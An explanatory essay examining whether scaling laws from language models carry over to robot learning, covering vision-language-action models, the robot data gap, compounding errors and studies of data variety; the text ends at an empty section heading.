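# Scaling Laws and Robotics: Will Larger Multimodal Models Produce Large Gains?

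## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a machine-learning model's error from its size, training data or training compute. OpenAI researchers published such formulas for language models in 2020, and AI companies have since trained larger and larger models, expecting error to keep falling along the curve. It is much less clear whether robots follow a similar curve. A robot that folds laundry or plugs in a charger must turn camera images into movements, and its success depends on friction, timing and contact as well as knowing what a shirt or a plug is.

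*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable text exist, and notes that there is no comparable public stock of robot data. This shortage hardly matters if large models become good at physical tasks as a by-product of training on text, images and code, but otherwise somebody has to record the missing data.

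"Scaling works for robots" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

The robot-data claim is that a robot model's error falls predictably as people record more robot data. To test it, a laboratory trains the same model on increasing amounts of data, fits a curve to the errors from the smaller runs, and checks whether the curve predicts the error of a larger run.

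The backbone claim is that a larger backbone makes a better robot policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. The backbone, found in many robot models, is a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, mostly from the web. We learn little about this claim by comparing published robot models by size, because they also differ in their robot data. A direct test swaps the backbone and holds the rest fixed. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ScaleVLA* with backbones from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), keeping the action-producing part, the robot recordings and the training budget the same. However, their largest backbone comes from a different model family than the smaller ones and uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, so it differs from them in more than size.

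The most ambitious claim, the general-model claim, is that general models (large multimodal models trained mostly on text, images, code and computer use) will come to control robots well without robot-specific training. The test is to freeze such a model's weights, connect it to a robot through a harness (software that feeds it images, offers it commands and carries out the ones it chooses) and count the tasks it completes. Running successive general models through the same harness then shows whether newer ones do better.

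"Without robot-specific training" can still allow a model to learn from robot examples. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Where a benchmark had training recordings, the model could go through them beforehand and write notes and code for itself. This is in-context learning, which means learning from examples supplied at use time, with the weights unchanged. Nobody trained the model on those robots, but somebody still had to record the examples, so success under these conditions supports a weaker claim than success without examples.

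Only the backbone claim and the general-model claim bear on whether larger multimodal models will by themselves bring large gains. Even if the robot-data claim is right, it may imply only that robots improve as fast as people can record data for them.

### The formula

A common form of scaling law is

L = L0 + A × N^(−a)

L is the model's error on data it did not train on. N is the quantity the experimenter increases, which can be parameters, training examples or compute. L0 is the floor, the error that would remain however large N became, because some of any data is unpredictable. The rest, A × N^(−a), is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. It follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in N multiplies it by the same factor, 10^(−a).

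If a = 0.1, a tenfold increase in N multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which cuts it by about 21%. The next tenfold increase cuts 21% of what remains. Improvement can therefore be predictable and still require very large increases in N. Halving the reducible error takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times as much. The total error falls by a smaller percentage because it includes the floor. With a floor of 1.0 and a reducible error of 0.5, a tenfold increase in N lowers the total from 1.50 to about 1.40, a drop of 7%.

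An exponent of 0.1 is close to what the first studies measured. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found exponents of about 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, using a formula with no separate floor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the error by 0.95. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, which is why people took them seriously as a basis for planning. But the trends held only when nothing else was the bottleneck. When a model grew and its data did not, or the reverse, the returns diminished. That condition matters in robotics, where a laboratory can obtain a bigger backbone far more easily than more robot recordings.

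In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used over 400 models to fit a formula with a floor and one power-law term each for model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, then outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute, having trained on four times as much text. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier group's use of a single learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the model, for runs of every length. Fits to a handful of robot experiments deserve at least as much caution as these language fits, which differed partly because of a training detail even though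 both groups had far more data than any roboticist has.

These laws also describe average prediction error, which doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that a language model's average error can follow a smooth power law, but its results on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse with scale.

### From camera image to movement

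A specialised robot model is trained on robot or human movement data to output robot actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a specialised robot model built on a pretrained vision-language model. One example is π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues built at the company Physical Intelligence (*π0*, 2024).

The model receives images from two or three cameras, a written instruction, and the current angles of the robot's joints. A backbone of 3 billion parameters converts the images and the instruction into features, which are long lists of numbers that represent the scene and the request. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action head, reads these features and produces an action chunk, a short sequence of movements (50 in π0) output all at once. The action head starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps until they form a plausible motion. The robot then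 moves at up to 50 commands a second, the cameras supply new images, and the process repeats.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses chunks to limit the errors that compound over time in fine work such as slotting in a battery. Chunks also help when the backbone is large, because the slow part of the model runs once per chunk instead of once per movement. But the robot moves without fresh visual information until the next chunk begins. As a compromise, in one set of simulated tasks, Yu and colleagues had the robot carry out eight of every 16 generated movements before looking again.

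The models learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a remotely operated robot or a person doing a task correctly. As Potter explains, the model receives the camera images and robot state from one moment of a recording and predicts the next actions. Training software compares the prediction with what the demonstrator did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. Remote operation produces data that fit the robot's body exactly, but every hour of it occupies a robot and a person.

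The phrase "a bigger VLA" is ambiguous. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) splits the system into a vision encoder, a language backbone and an action head, and a designer can enlarge each separately. Enlarging the action head would provide little evidence about the value of larger general models.

The form of the commands also matters. A policy can specify the gripper's position and orientation, leaving other software to calculate the joint angles (inverse kinematics), or it can output the joint angles itself. Gripper positions correspond naturally to what a camera shows, but the conversion to joint angles can fail in some arm positions. Joint commands avoid the conversion but require the policy to learn the geometry of the arm. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in more than 13,000 trials on physical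 robots. Joint commands did better with ample data and training, while gripper commands did better when a policy had to transfer to a new robot or setting.

The form of the commands affected the scores even more. With one type of policy on a single arm, commanding changes in gripper position instead of absolute positions raised the average progress score from 69.0 to 89.6. Not every difference between two robot models should therefore be credited to their size. The form of the commands also affects general models. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse when it had to specify joint angles directly than when it could give gripper commands.

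### Prediction error, simulated success and physical success

Researchers report progress using three measures that are easy to confuse. Validation action error is the distance between the movements a model predicts and those recorded in demonstrations it did not train on, so measuring it does not require a robot. Success in simulation is the share of trials in which a simulated robot completes the task. Success on a physical robot is the same share measured in real trials, where somebody has to watch each one and reset the objects by hand.

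*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far the first of these measures can mislead. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of one task, picking out a green ball and dropping it in a basket, and compared their errors with their success in 930 trials on a low-cost arm. For each policy, more demonstrations brought lower error and more success. One policy succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. Both measures therefore support the robot-data claim at this small scale.

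At 200 demonstrations, policies with lower validation error tended to do worse on the robot. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of its trials the arm never left its resting position. Validation error cannot capture this failure, because the person eventually moved in every demonstration. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of the recordings, matched versions of that policy went from 2 successes in 40 trials to 34 in 70, while their validation scores looked slightly worse.

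Some of the reversal is an artefact, since the policies predicted different distances into the future and distant movements are harder to predict. But two policies that predicted equally far ahead had nearly identical errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials.

One ball-sorting task on one cheap arm cannot settle how large the gap usually is, but the mechanism behind it is general. A test on recordings always shows the model a situation that a competent demonstrator reached. On a robot, the policy's own small mistakes lead to situations that no demonstration contains, where it makes further mistakes. A smooth power law in validation action error therefore shows that prediction is improving, but only trials can establish how much this improves task completion.

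Simulated trials close part of the gap, since the policy has to respond to the results of its own movements. But easy benchmarks leave no room for a larger backbone to show an advantage once most policies succeed. On two of the four task groups in LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks, Yu and colleagues found nearly all their policies close to 100%. Out-of-distribution tests, which use objects, scenes or positions unlike those in the training data, give stronger evidence. Simulation also allows more retrying than physical hardware does. Researchers can give a simulated robot ten times the usual number of steps, while safety, mechanical limits and time rule out much of that retrying on a physical one.

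### How language models entered robotics

The idea that better language models make better robots dates from before ChatGPT. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presented SayCan, a Google system that used a language model to choose among skills a robot already had, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. For each skill, the system multiplied the language model's probability that the skill was a useful next step by a separately trained estimate of how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, and the system repeated the process until the plan was complete.

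On 101 kitchen instructions, SayCan with the 540-billion-parameter language model PaLM chose a correct plan 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. With FLAN, an older 137-billion-parameter model, it chose a correct plan 70% of the time and completed the task 61% of the time. Ahn and colleagues called this the first time that an improvement in language models had translated into a similar improvement in robotics.

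This result is weak evidence for a scaling claim. Two models are too few to show a trend, and these two differed in training data as well as size. More importantly, the robot's movement skills stayed the same throughout. PaLM improved the choice of what to do next, which helps only if the robot can carry out the chosen action. When the team added drawer-opening skills, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only 33% of them.

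*PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model, scaled up to 562 billion parameters, that takes in camera images directly. Training it on web material and robot tasks together improved its results on the robot tasks, an early sign that general knowledge carries over. To control a robot, the model still produced a written plan, and separate policies carried out the movements. Driess and colleagues also found that the leading vision-language models could not solve robot reasoning problems without further training, so in 2023 the general-model claim was failing even at the planning stage.

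A few months later, RT-2 combined the planner and the mover in one model. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) coined the term vision-language-action model in *RT-2* for a system that outputs robot movements as text. Each command was eight whole numbers encoding the change in the gripper's position and rotation, how far it should open, and whether to stop. They trained versions of different sizes on web data and robot demonstrations together. RT-2 could place an object beside a number or icon that appeared in no robot recording. Web data therefore let it use learned movements in new ways, but Brohan and colleagues wrote that its physical skills were still limited to those in the robot data.

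Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes RT-2 as robotics' "GPT-3 moment", after the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without specific training for any of them. The comparison is slightly generous, since RT-2 did need robot demonstrations, but RT-2 gave people a reason to believe the backbone claim. The evidence for an actual scaling law was even weaker at that stage. Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, an early commentary on RT-2's predecessor RT-1 and related work, gave "not quite yet" as its verdict on such laws and noted that the RT-1 paper had only a brief comment on dataset size.

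The general-model claim became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that earlier general models gave a robot model high-level instructions, while Astra can specify the gripper positions itself, though it pauses for seconds at a time between movements.

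## Arguments from theory for and against carrying language scaling over to robots

Power laws also appear outside text. In 2020, Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to predict images, video, images paired with captions, and mathematics problems, and in each case error fell along a power law towards a floor. A recording of a robot's movements is also a sequence that a model can learn to predict, so it would be surprising if robot data behaved completely differently. But the exponents differed between kinds of data, and nobody can work out the exponent for robot data from the others.

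The essayist Gwern drew a much broader conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3. In the passage that Potter quotes, intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences", at a scale nobody could yet reach. On this view, robots need no special theory of movement, but they do need diverse experience, which a million recordings of one arm folding one towel would not provide.

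In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued that general methods using more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of the problem in chess, Go, speech and vision. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), expects the same in robotics. He writes that since GPT-2, training objectives, data and scale have mattered more to language models than architecture. He expects robotics, like language models, to begin with large-scale imitation, followed by reinforcement learning.

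Vedder also writes that GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released vision-language model whose pretraining included both first-person human video and recordings of remotely operated robots. He attributes its ability to control robots on basic tasks to this data. If he is right, Astra shows that a general model can learn from movement data, but it doesn't show that such a model can learn movement from text and pictures alone.

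Web pretraining might still save robots a great deal of learning, as Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in an interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025). A vision-language model can look at a "slippery floor" sign and guess what will happen to someone who walks past it, without having fallen itself. Levine also expects models to combine skills in new ways. His company's laundry robot once picked up two shirts by accident, folded one and threw the other back in the bin, which nobody had planned. This is an anecdote, and Levine acknowledged that in a similar case, when a robot stood a fallen shopping bag upright, somebody may have demonstrated the movement before. He described what web models supply as somewhat abstract knowledge, such as what an object is and roughly where it lies in an image. That is a good reason to put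 a pretrained backbone inside a robot policy, but a weaker reason to expect the backbone to control the robot by itself.

### How large is the data gap?

Vedder calls robotics "science rich and data poor". He argues that the web worked so well for language models because almost every new page contained something new.

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025). Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at UC Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots. He writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset from remotely operated robots then contained about one year's worth. At that rate of collection, he says, a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away.

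The first number is easy to reproduce. Potter reports that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute, or about 333 tokens, would need 60 billion minutes to read 20 trillion tokens, which is about 114,000 years.

The estimate of the waiting time is much weaker, because it assumes that collection never speeds up. Suppose people record one year of data this year and double their output every year. The total after n years is 2^n − 1, which passes 100,000 in year 17. If output grows tenfold every year, it takes six years. A fixed fleet could also close the gap, which is about 876 million hours. If a robot with one operator might record 2,000 hours a year, 44,000 robots and operators would need ten years rather than 100,000, though this would be very expensive.

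The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Our reader takes in between five and six tokens a second. A two-armed robot that records 14 joint values 50 times a second produces 700 numbers a second, not counting images. If we count numbers instead of tokens for the robot, the gap shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to roughly 800. That figure is too low, because each joint reading is nearly the same as the last. Levine made the same point to Patel, and estimated that his company's data was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than multimodal training datasets. A serious estimate of the gap can be anywhere from ten to 100,000, depending on what we compare.

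None of these figures shows how much data a robot needs. Levine thinks it more useful to ask how much a robot needs before it can do paid work, because working robots record more data as they go. Goldberg agrees about this "data flywheel". His company's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. (His seminar abstract gives the total as 200,000 hours, which matches if we count round the clock.) That would cut the gap to a factor of about 4,500, but package sorting is one narrow job, and Goldberg says general-purpose robots need varied tasks, objects and places. According to Leiphone's July 2026 report, *具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？*, he still uses the 100,000-year figure, although some companies now train on hundreds of thousands of hours of movement data.

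There may also be a way around the gap. Goldberg accepts that Sutton will be right in the end, but for now he would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planners, to get robots into service. Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, asks whether AI could automate that engineering, assembling the software for perception, grasping, planning and recovery. A general model would need to be good at programming to do this, and there is plenty of text about programming. This seems the most promising theoretical argument for the general-model claim, since the model wouldn't need to have learned movement from the web.

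### Can other data stand in for robot recordings?

Simulation is the obvious substitute. Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but not for handling objects, where friction and small deformations matter and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, likewise reports trouble simulating flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts. It finds simulation most successful for training a base model, which developers then refine on data that match the robot and task more closely.

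Goldberg estimates that YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, but he objects that nobody can reliably recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. CMU Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes a system that translates people's actions in video into movements for a multifingered robot hand. Robots trained this way performed a variety of physical tasks, so the objection no longer holds in every case, but this is still far from general skill.

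In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine raises a different objection that applies even if the conversion works. He argues that substitute data help directly only with behaviours that work on the real robot, are possible in the substitute, and don't let the model tell the two apart. Stronger models are better at telling them apart, so substitute data help directly with fewer behaviours as models improve. Developers can hide the differences, for instance by editing human hands to look like grippers, but this removes information that a strong model could have used. Levine concludes that simulation, human video and handheld-gripper recordings should supplement robot data and cannot replace them.

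One reader of the essay objected that it is close to a tautology to say the best training is on the task itself, and that the real question is how much of it a robot needs, since tennis players build most of their skill in drills. Another suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell them from reality. A third pointed out that one language model handles many languages and transfers abilities between them. This last reply is the most interesting, because a large model might similarly distinguish a simulator from a real kitchen and still use what they have in common. Levine partly agrees. He told Patel that a model well grounded in real data gets more out of simulation, much as language models now benefit from synthetic text. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much robot data must come first, which only experiments can settle.

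People who accept the case for general methods and more computation in *The Bitter Lesson* also disagree about which data to train on. Vedder is highly confident that robots will learn through reinforcement learning in simulators that copy real scenes. Sutton, who wrote the essay, now calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

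### Touch, and skills that nobody writes down

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that more video will not help if it leaves out the touch information a robot needs. He says the famous successes of machine learning did not start from raw data. Speech systems used sound processing that engineers had developed for telephones, and image systems used cameras and a network structure modelled on animal vision. In both cases people already knew how to record a signal so that a distant person could understand it, but nobody has done this for touch.

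Touch also provides a lot of information. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long.

The woman in the video still lights the match, which suggests that losing a sense may make a task slower and less reliable, but not impossible. She could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand, however, so the video does not show what vision alone can do. Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a towel needs only a pinch grip, one to three centimetres of precision and a view of the cloth. Touch is therefore a serious objection for some tasks and a minor one for others. The objection is strongest against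 the general-model claim, because a laboratory can add touch sensors to its robots and record what they measure, but the web contains almost no touch data.

A related worry goes back to Hans Moravec, who noticed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers play chess and calculate than see and walk. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was recent and so perhaps less difficult than it feels. If he is right, a model's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to its progress in physical tasks such as using a screwdriver. Training on text makes the problem worse, because people rarely write down what they do without thinking, such as how hard they squeeze a cup.

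However, Moravec's paradox describes the methods of his time. Recognising objects was once hard for machines, until large datasets changed that. The blog post *Moravec's paradox* relays the argument that simulation could make up for millions of years of evolution, but this argument depends on the same disputed physics. Levine also takes encouragement from the paradox. His company's model could fold clothes with only about one second of memory, and he thinks practised physical skill needs little deliberate thought.

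That last point is a reason to doubt that larger models will bring large gains. If folding a shirt needs little reasoning, extra reasoning ability may not improve it much. More parameters also compete with fast reactions and long memory for the same computing power each time the robot decides what to do, as Patel pointed out to Levine. Levine answered that a slower process could plan while a faster one reacts, with some of the planning done away from the robot.

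### Why smooth error need not give smooth success

Suppose robot data do follow a power law, and a policy becomes steadily less likely to make a mistake at each step. A task usually has many steps, so even rare mistakes add up. A robot that makes one decision a second takes 100 steps in under two minutes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%.

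The failure rate halves from each row of the table to the next. The last column assumes that the robot notices nine in ten failures and retries the failed step once, with the same chance of success.

| Failure rate per step | Success over 100 steps, no retries | Success over 100 steps, with retries |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 58% |
| 2% | 13% | 79% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 0.25% | 78% | 97% |
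| 0.125% | 88% | 99% |

The failure rate halves from each row to the next, but success without retries rises by about 12 points, then 23, 24, 17 and 10. Someone might mistake the first three rows alone for a breakthrough, or the last three for a plateau. If the failure rate follows a power law with exponent 0.5, each halving needs four times as much data. With an exponent of 0.1, it needs roughly a thousand times as much.

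This calculation treats a step as simply passed or failed. In imitation learning, mistakes can also compound once the robot leaves the demonstrated situations. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classic analysis in 2010:

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT²

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. ε is the chance that the policy acts differently from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. The chance that the policy has made a mistake by step t is at most tε. In the worst case, every step from the first mistake onward costs 1. Adding up ε + 2ε + … + Tε gives εT(T+1)/2, which is never more than εT². The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task has both more chances for a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can affect.

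Doubling the length of a task therefore quadruples the limit on the extra cost. For a task of 100 steps, the limit is ten steps' worth of extra cost when ε is 0.1%. When ε is 1%, the limit is 100 steps' worth, which is uninformative because the task has only 100 steps.

The bound is a worst case that assumes the policy never recovers and training covers only the demonstrator's own situations. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, a remedy in which the policy acts, an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reaches, and training then includes those corrections. If ε now measures error in the policy's own situations, and the expert needs at most u steps to repair a single mistake, the extra cost is at most εuT, which grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. Vedder says robotics laboratories already use recipes built on DAgger,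 but he doubts that people can keep correcting a model on every new task. He looks to reinforcement learning because it scores whole attempts, including recoveries.

In the table, recovering from nine in ten failures raises success at a 1% failure rate from 37% to 90%, the same gain as cutting the failure rate tenfold. Restarting the whole task helps less, since three independent attempts at 37% give about a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. Levine thinks household work suits recovery better than driving does, because a robot can usually pick up a dropped shirt, whereas a mistake on the road may be impossible to undo.

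Retrying does little when the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. A policy that misjudges how a latch works will probably misjudge it again, and extra attempts would not have helped Cowling's motionless arm. A robot also can't retry after breaking a glass. Failures may also cluster in a few difficult scenes, which would make the independent-steps calculation too pessimistic about the other scenes.

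It is better to convert a success curve into a failure rate before extrapolating it. With no retries and independent steps, the failure rate per step is roughly −ln(S)/T, where S is the success rate on the whole task and T is the number of steps. Raising success from 37% to 90% then requires cutting the failure rate about tenfold, and so does raising it from 90% to 99%, although the second gain looks much smaller on a chart. A floor in the failure rate also limits success. If missing touch data causes a failure on 0.5% of steps however much video the model has seen, success on a 100-step task cannot exceed 61% without retries.

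A forecaster can't use selected successes as the starting point for such a curve. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a demonstration video may show the one success in 100 attempts, and a policy in the table's first row would produce such a video about once in 60 attempts. The rules on retries also have to be the same for every point on the curve. Otherwise the forecaster may credit a larger model with a gain that came from letting the robot try again.

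## Academic studies: a pooling of published papers and experiments with controlled demonstrations

*Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), the broadest academic study of scaling in robotics, pools published results and contains no new experiments. Sartor and Thompson searched 198 papers on robot models, and on language models used in robotics, for results at several data sizes, model sizes or amounts of compute. A later version covers 327 papers. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, the later version concludes that robots generally get better along a power law when researchers add data, parameters or compute, and that the gains come faster than they do on language tasks. That would be very good news for robotics, but the finding needs caution because of the way the study combines its papers. A few experiments that control the robot's training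 data provide better evidence.

### Pooling published papers

Sartor and Thompson found their papers through surveys, lists on the code-sharing site GitHub, newsletters and personalised news feeds. About a fifth of the 198 compared results at different scales. The tasks ranged from navigation to handling objects, and there is no common unit of difficulty for them. To put them on one scale, Sartor and Thompson subtracted each success rate from 100% and fitted a curve to the failure rates:

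failure rate = floor + A × N^(−a)

They fitted it separately to each set of results. Because A absorbs the task's difficulty and the unit in which a paper counts its data, they could compare the exponent a across papers even where the scores were not comparable.

The table gives the median exponents from the first version. The last two columns, calculated from these exponents, show how many times larger N must become to halve the reducible part of the failure rate, first using all the curves in the row and then only those that fitted well.

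| What increases | Curves | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve failures | Same, good fits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 24 | 0.10 | 750 times | 100 times |
| Robot data, all tasks | 98 | 0.22 | 24 times | 14 times |
| Robot data, tasks seen in training | 15 | 0.38 | 6 times | 6 times |
| Robot data, unseen tasks | 27 | 0.11 | 460 times | 20 times |
| Size of the robot model | 24 | 0.18 | 45 times | 6 times |
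| Size of a language model used in a robot | 6 | 0.16 | 83 times | 32 times |

With the exponent of 0.22 for robot data, ten times as much data multiplies the reducible failure rate by about 0.6. If all failures are reducible, a robot that fails 40% of the time would fail 24% of the time with ten times the data, 15% with a hundred times and 9% with a thousand times. A laboratory that started with 1,000 demonstrations would need a million to reach 9%.

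The figures for unseen tasks matter most for a general-purpose robot, but they are the least stable. Excluding the nine of 27 curves that fit poorly cuts the required increase from 460-fold to 20-fold. The 20-fold figure is probably too optimistic, because a curve may fit poorly when more data helped little.

Sartor and Thompson also excluded about 10% of the studies from the start because their exponents fell outside the range the two considered plausible. In some of these studies, performance got worse with scale, so their conclusion that performance consistently improves is partly a result of the exclusion. Publication bias favors the same conclusion, since researchers have little reason to publish results showing that a larger model does no better.

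Most of the studies also have only a few points. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can often pass exactly through three points whatever the true relationship is. The data curves' median R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit) is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. All 24 compute curves come from a single paper, so they are far from 24 independent results.

The evidence on larger language models is thinner still. Eleven papers supplied 79 comparisons between language models of different sizes, but only six of these included three or more sizes. The 95% confidence interval for the mean exponent runs from 0.01 to 0.44. Halving the reducible failures would take a model five times larger at the top of that range and about 10^30 times larger at the bottom. The interval is so wide that we learn almost nothing about how much a bigger general model helps a robot.

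I would also put little weight on the claim that robots scale faster than language models. Sartor and Thompson compared their robot exponents with an exponent of about 0.07 for language, and found them closer to those for image generation. But a robot's failure rate and a language model's average error in predicting words are different quantities. The fits also differ. Kaplan and colleagues' language formula had no floor, and adding one makes the fitted exponent larger. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and got exponents of about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, which are at least as large as the robot medians.

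### Varying places, objects and repetitions separately

Another weakness of a pooled exponent for "data" is that it treats a thousand recordings from one kitchen like one recording from each of a thousand kitchens. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the two, which remains the reference design for this kind of work.

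The study focused on two tasks. In one, a robot arm picks up a bottle, tilts it into a mug and sets it on a coaster (the cap stays on, so nothing spills). In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it on a mouse pad. People recorded the demonstrations with handheld grippers, which let them work in many real places without moving a robot.

For each task, the researchers ran the experiment with 32 objects in one environment, with one object in 32 environments, and with 32 environments that each had its own object. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each object, environment or pair. For each version of the experiment, they trained 21 policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, environments or pairs, using from about 3% to 100% of the demonstrations.

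Each policy ran 40 trials on a physical robot, with objects or places that were not in its training data. A tester gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the total was scaled to a score between 0 and 1. The policies ran in random order, and each started from the same object positions. The whole project used over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials, far more than most academic work of this kind.

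The gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law in the number of objects, environments or pairs. Refitting the published scores gives these exponents:

| What increases | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Environments | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Environment-object pairs | 0.58 | 0.68 |

With an exponent of 0.68, halving the gap takes less than three times as many pairs. Halving failures in the pooled study took about 24 times as much data, so adding variety is far more efficient than simply adding data.

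Adding demonstrations with the same environments and objects helped only up to a point. In one test with 16 environments and 64 objects, Lin and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 400 to 6,400, but the pouring score went from 0.78 to 0.73 and the mouse score stayed at 0.63. More varied environments and objects raised scores even when the number of demonstrations stayed at roughly 450. Policies trained on four environment-object pairs scored 0.59 on pouring and 0.39 on the mouse task, while those trained on 32 pairs scored 0.77 and 0.85.

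They then tested the resulting recommendation, 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each, on folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people recorded the data for both in one afternoon. Success rates in new places with new objects were between 85% and 92.5% on all four tasks. With 40 trials per task, a measured rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%, but even the low end is impressive for data collected in an afternoon.

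Each of these policies does only one task, however. Lin and colleagues deliberately left out generalisation to new tasks, which they thought would require data from thousands of tasks. A robot that unplugs nearly any charger is useful, but the experiment doesn't show how many tasks it would have to learn before it could do one that nobody had demonstrated.

They also varied the size of the policy's parts. Small, medium and large versions of the pretrained image network scored 0.66, 0.81 and 0.90 on pouring, while enlarging the part that generates movements did not help. This offers some support for the idea behind the backbone claim. But the large image network scored 0.00 when they froze its weights and 0.03 when they trained it from scratch, so it needed both its earlier training on images and adjustment on robot data. This is some evidence against the view that visual knowledge can turn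 into movement without such adjustment, although a frozen image network is very different from a modern general model that can reason about what it sees.

### How far can one extrapolate six points?

Lin and colleagues used the curve from their mouse task to predict that a score of 0.99 in new places with new objects would take 1,191 environment-object pairs. Checking this prediction would be a proper test of a scaling law, but they left that to others.

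The prediction is very sensitive to which points go into the fit. If we drop the largest training set from the published scores and refit the curve, the predicted requirement rises to nearly 10,000 pairs. If we drop the two smallest instead, it falls to about 300. The original fit extrapolates to 37 times the largest number of pairs tested, and it includes no error floor because six points were too few to estimate one. If some mice are too flat for the gripper, no number of pairs will raise the score to 0.99.

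Predictions also depend on the formula chosen for the scaling curve. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict the results of a robot's movements, tried several formulas on smaller models and checked them against larger ones. The standard power law's errors were two to three times as large as those of a version whose exponent changes with scale. Such errors are tolerable when the next model is only slightly larger, but they compound over a long extrapolation.

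Measuring success instead of prediction error doesn't remove the problem, but it avoids a worse one, because a robot with lower prediction error can perform worse. In the pouring experiment, prediction error and the robot's score both rose at 16 training objects. A less compute-intensive way of adjusting the image network gave lower prediction error than full adjustment (0.0049 against 0.006) but also a lower score (0.72 against 0.90). Cowling found the same mismatch on a different robot in the ball-sorting task.

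### Later tests of the variety finding

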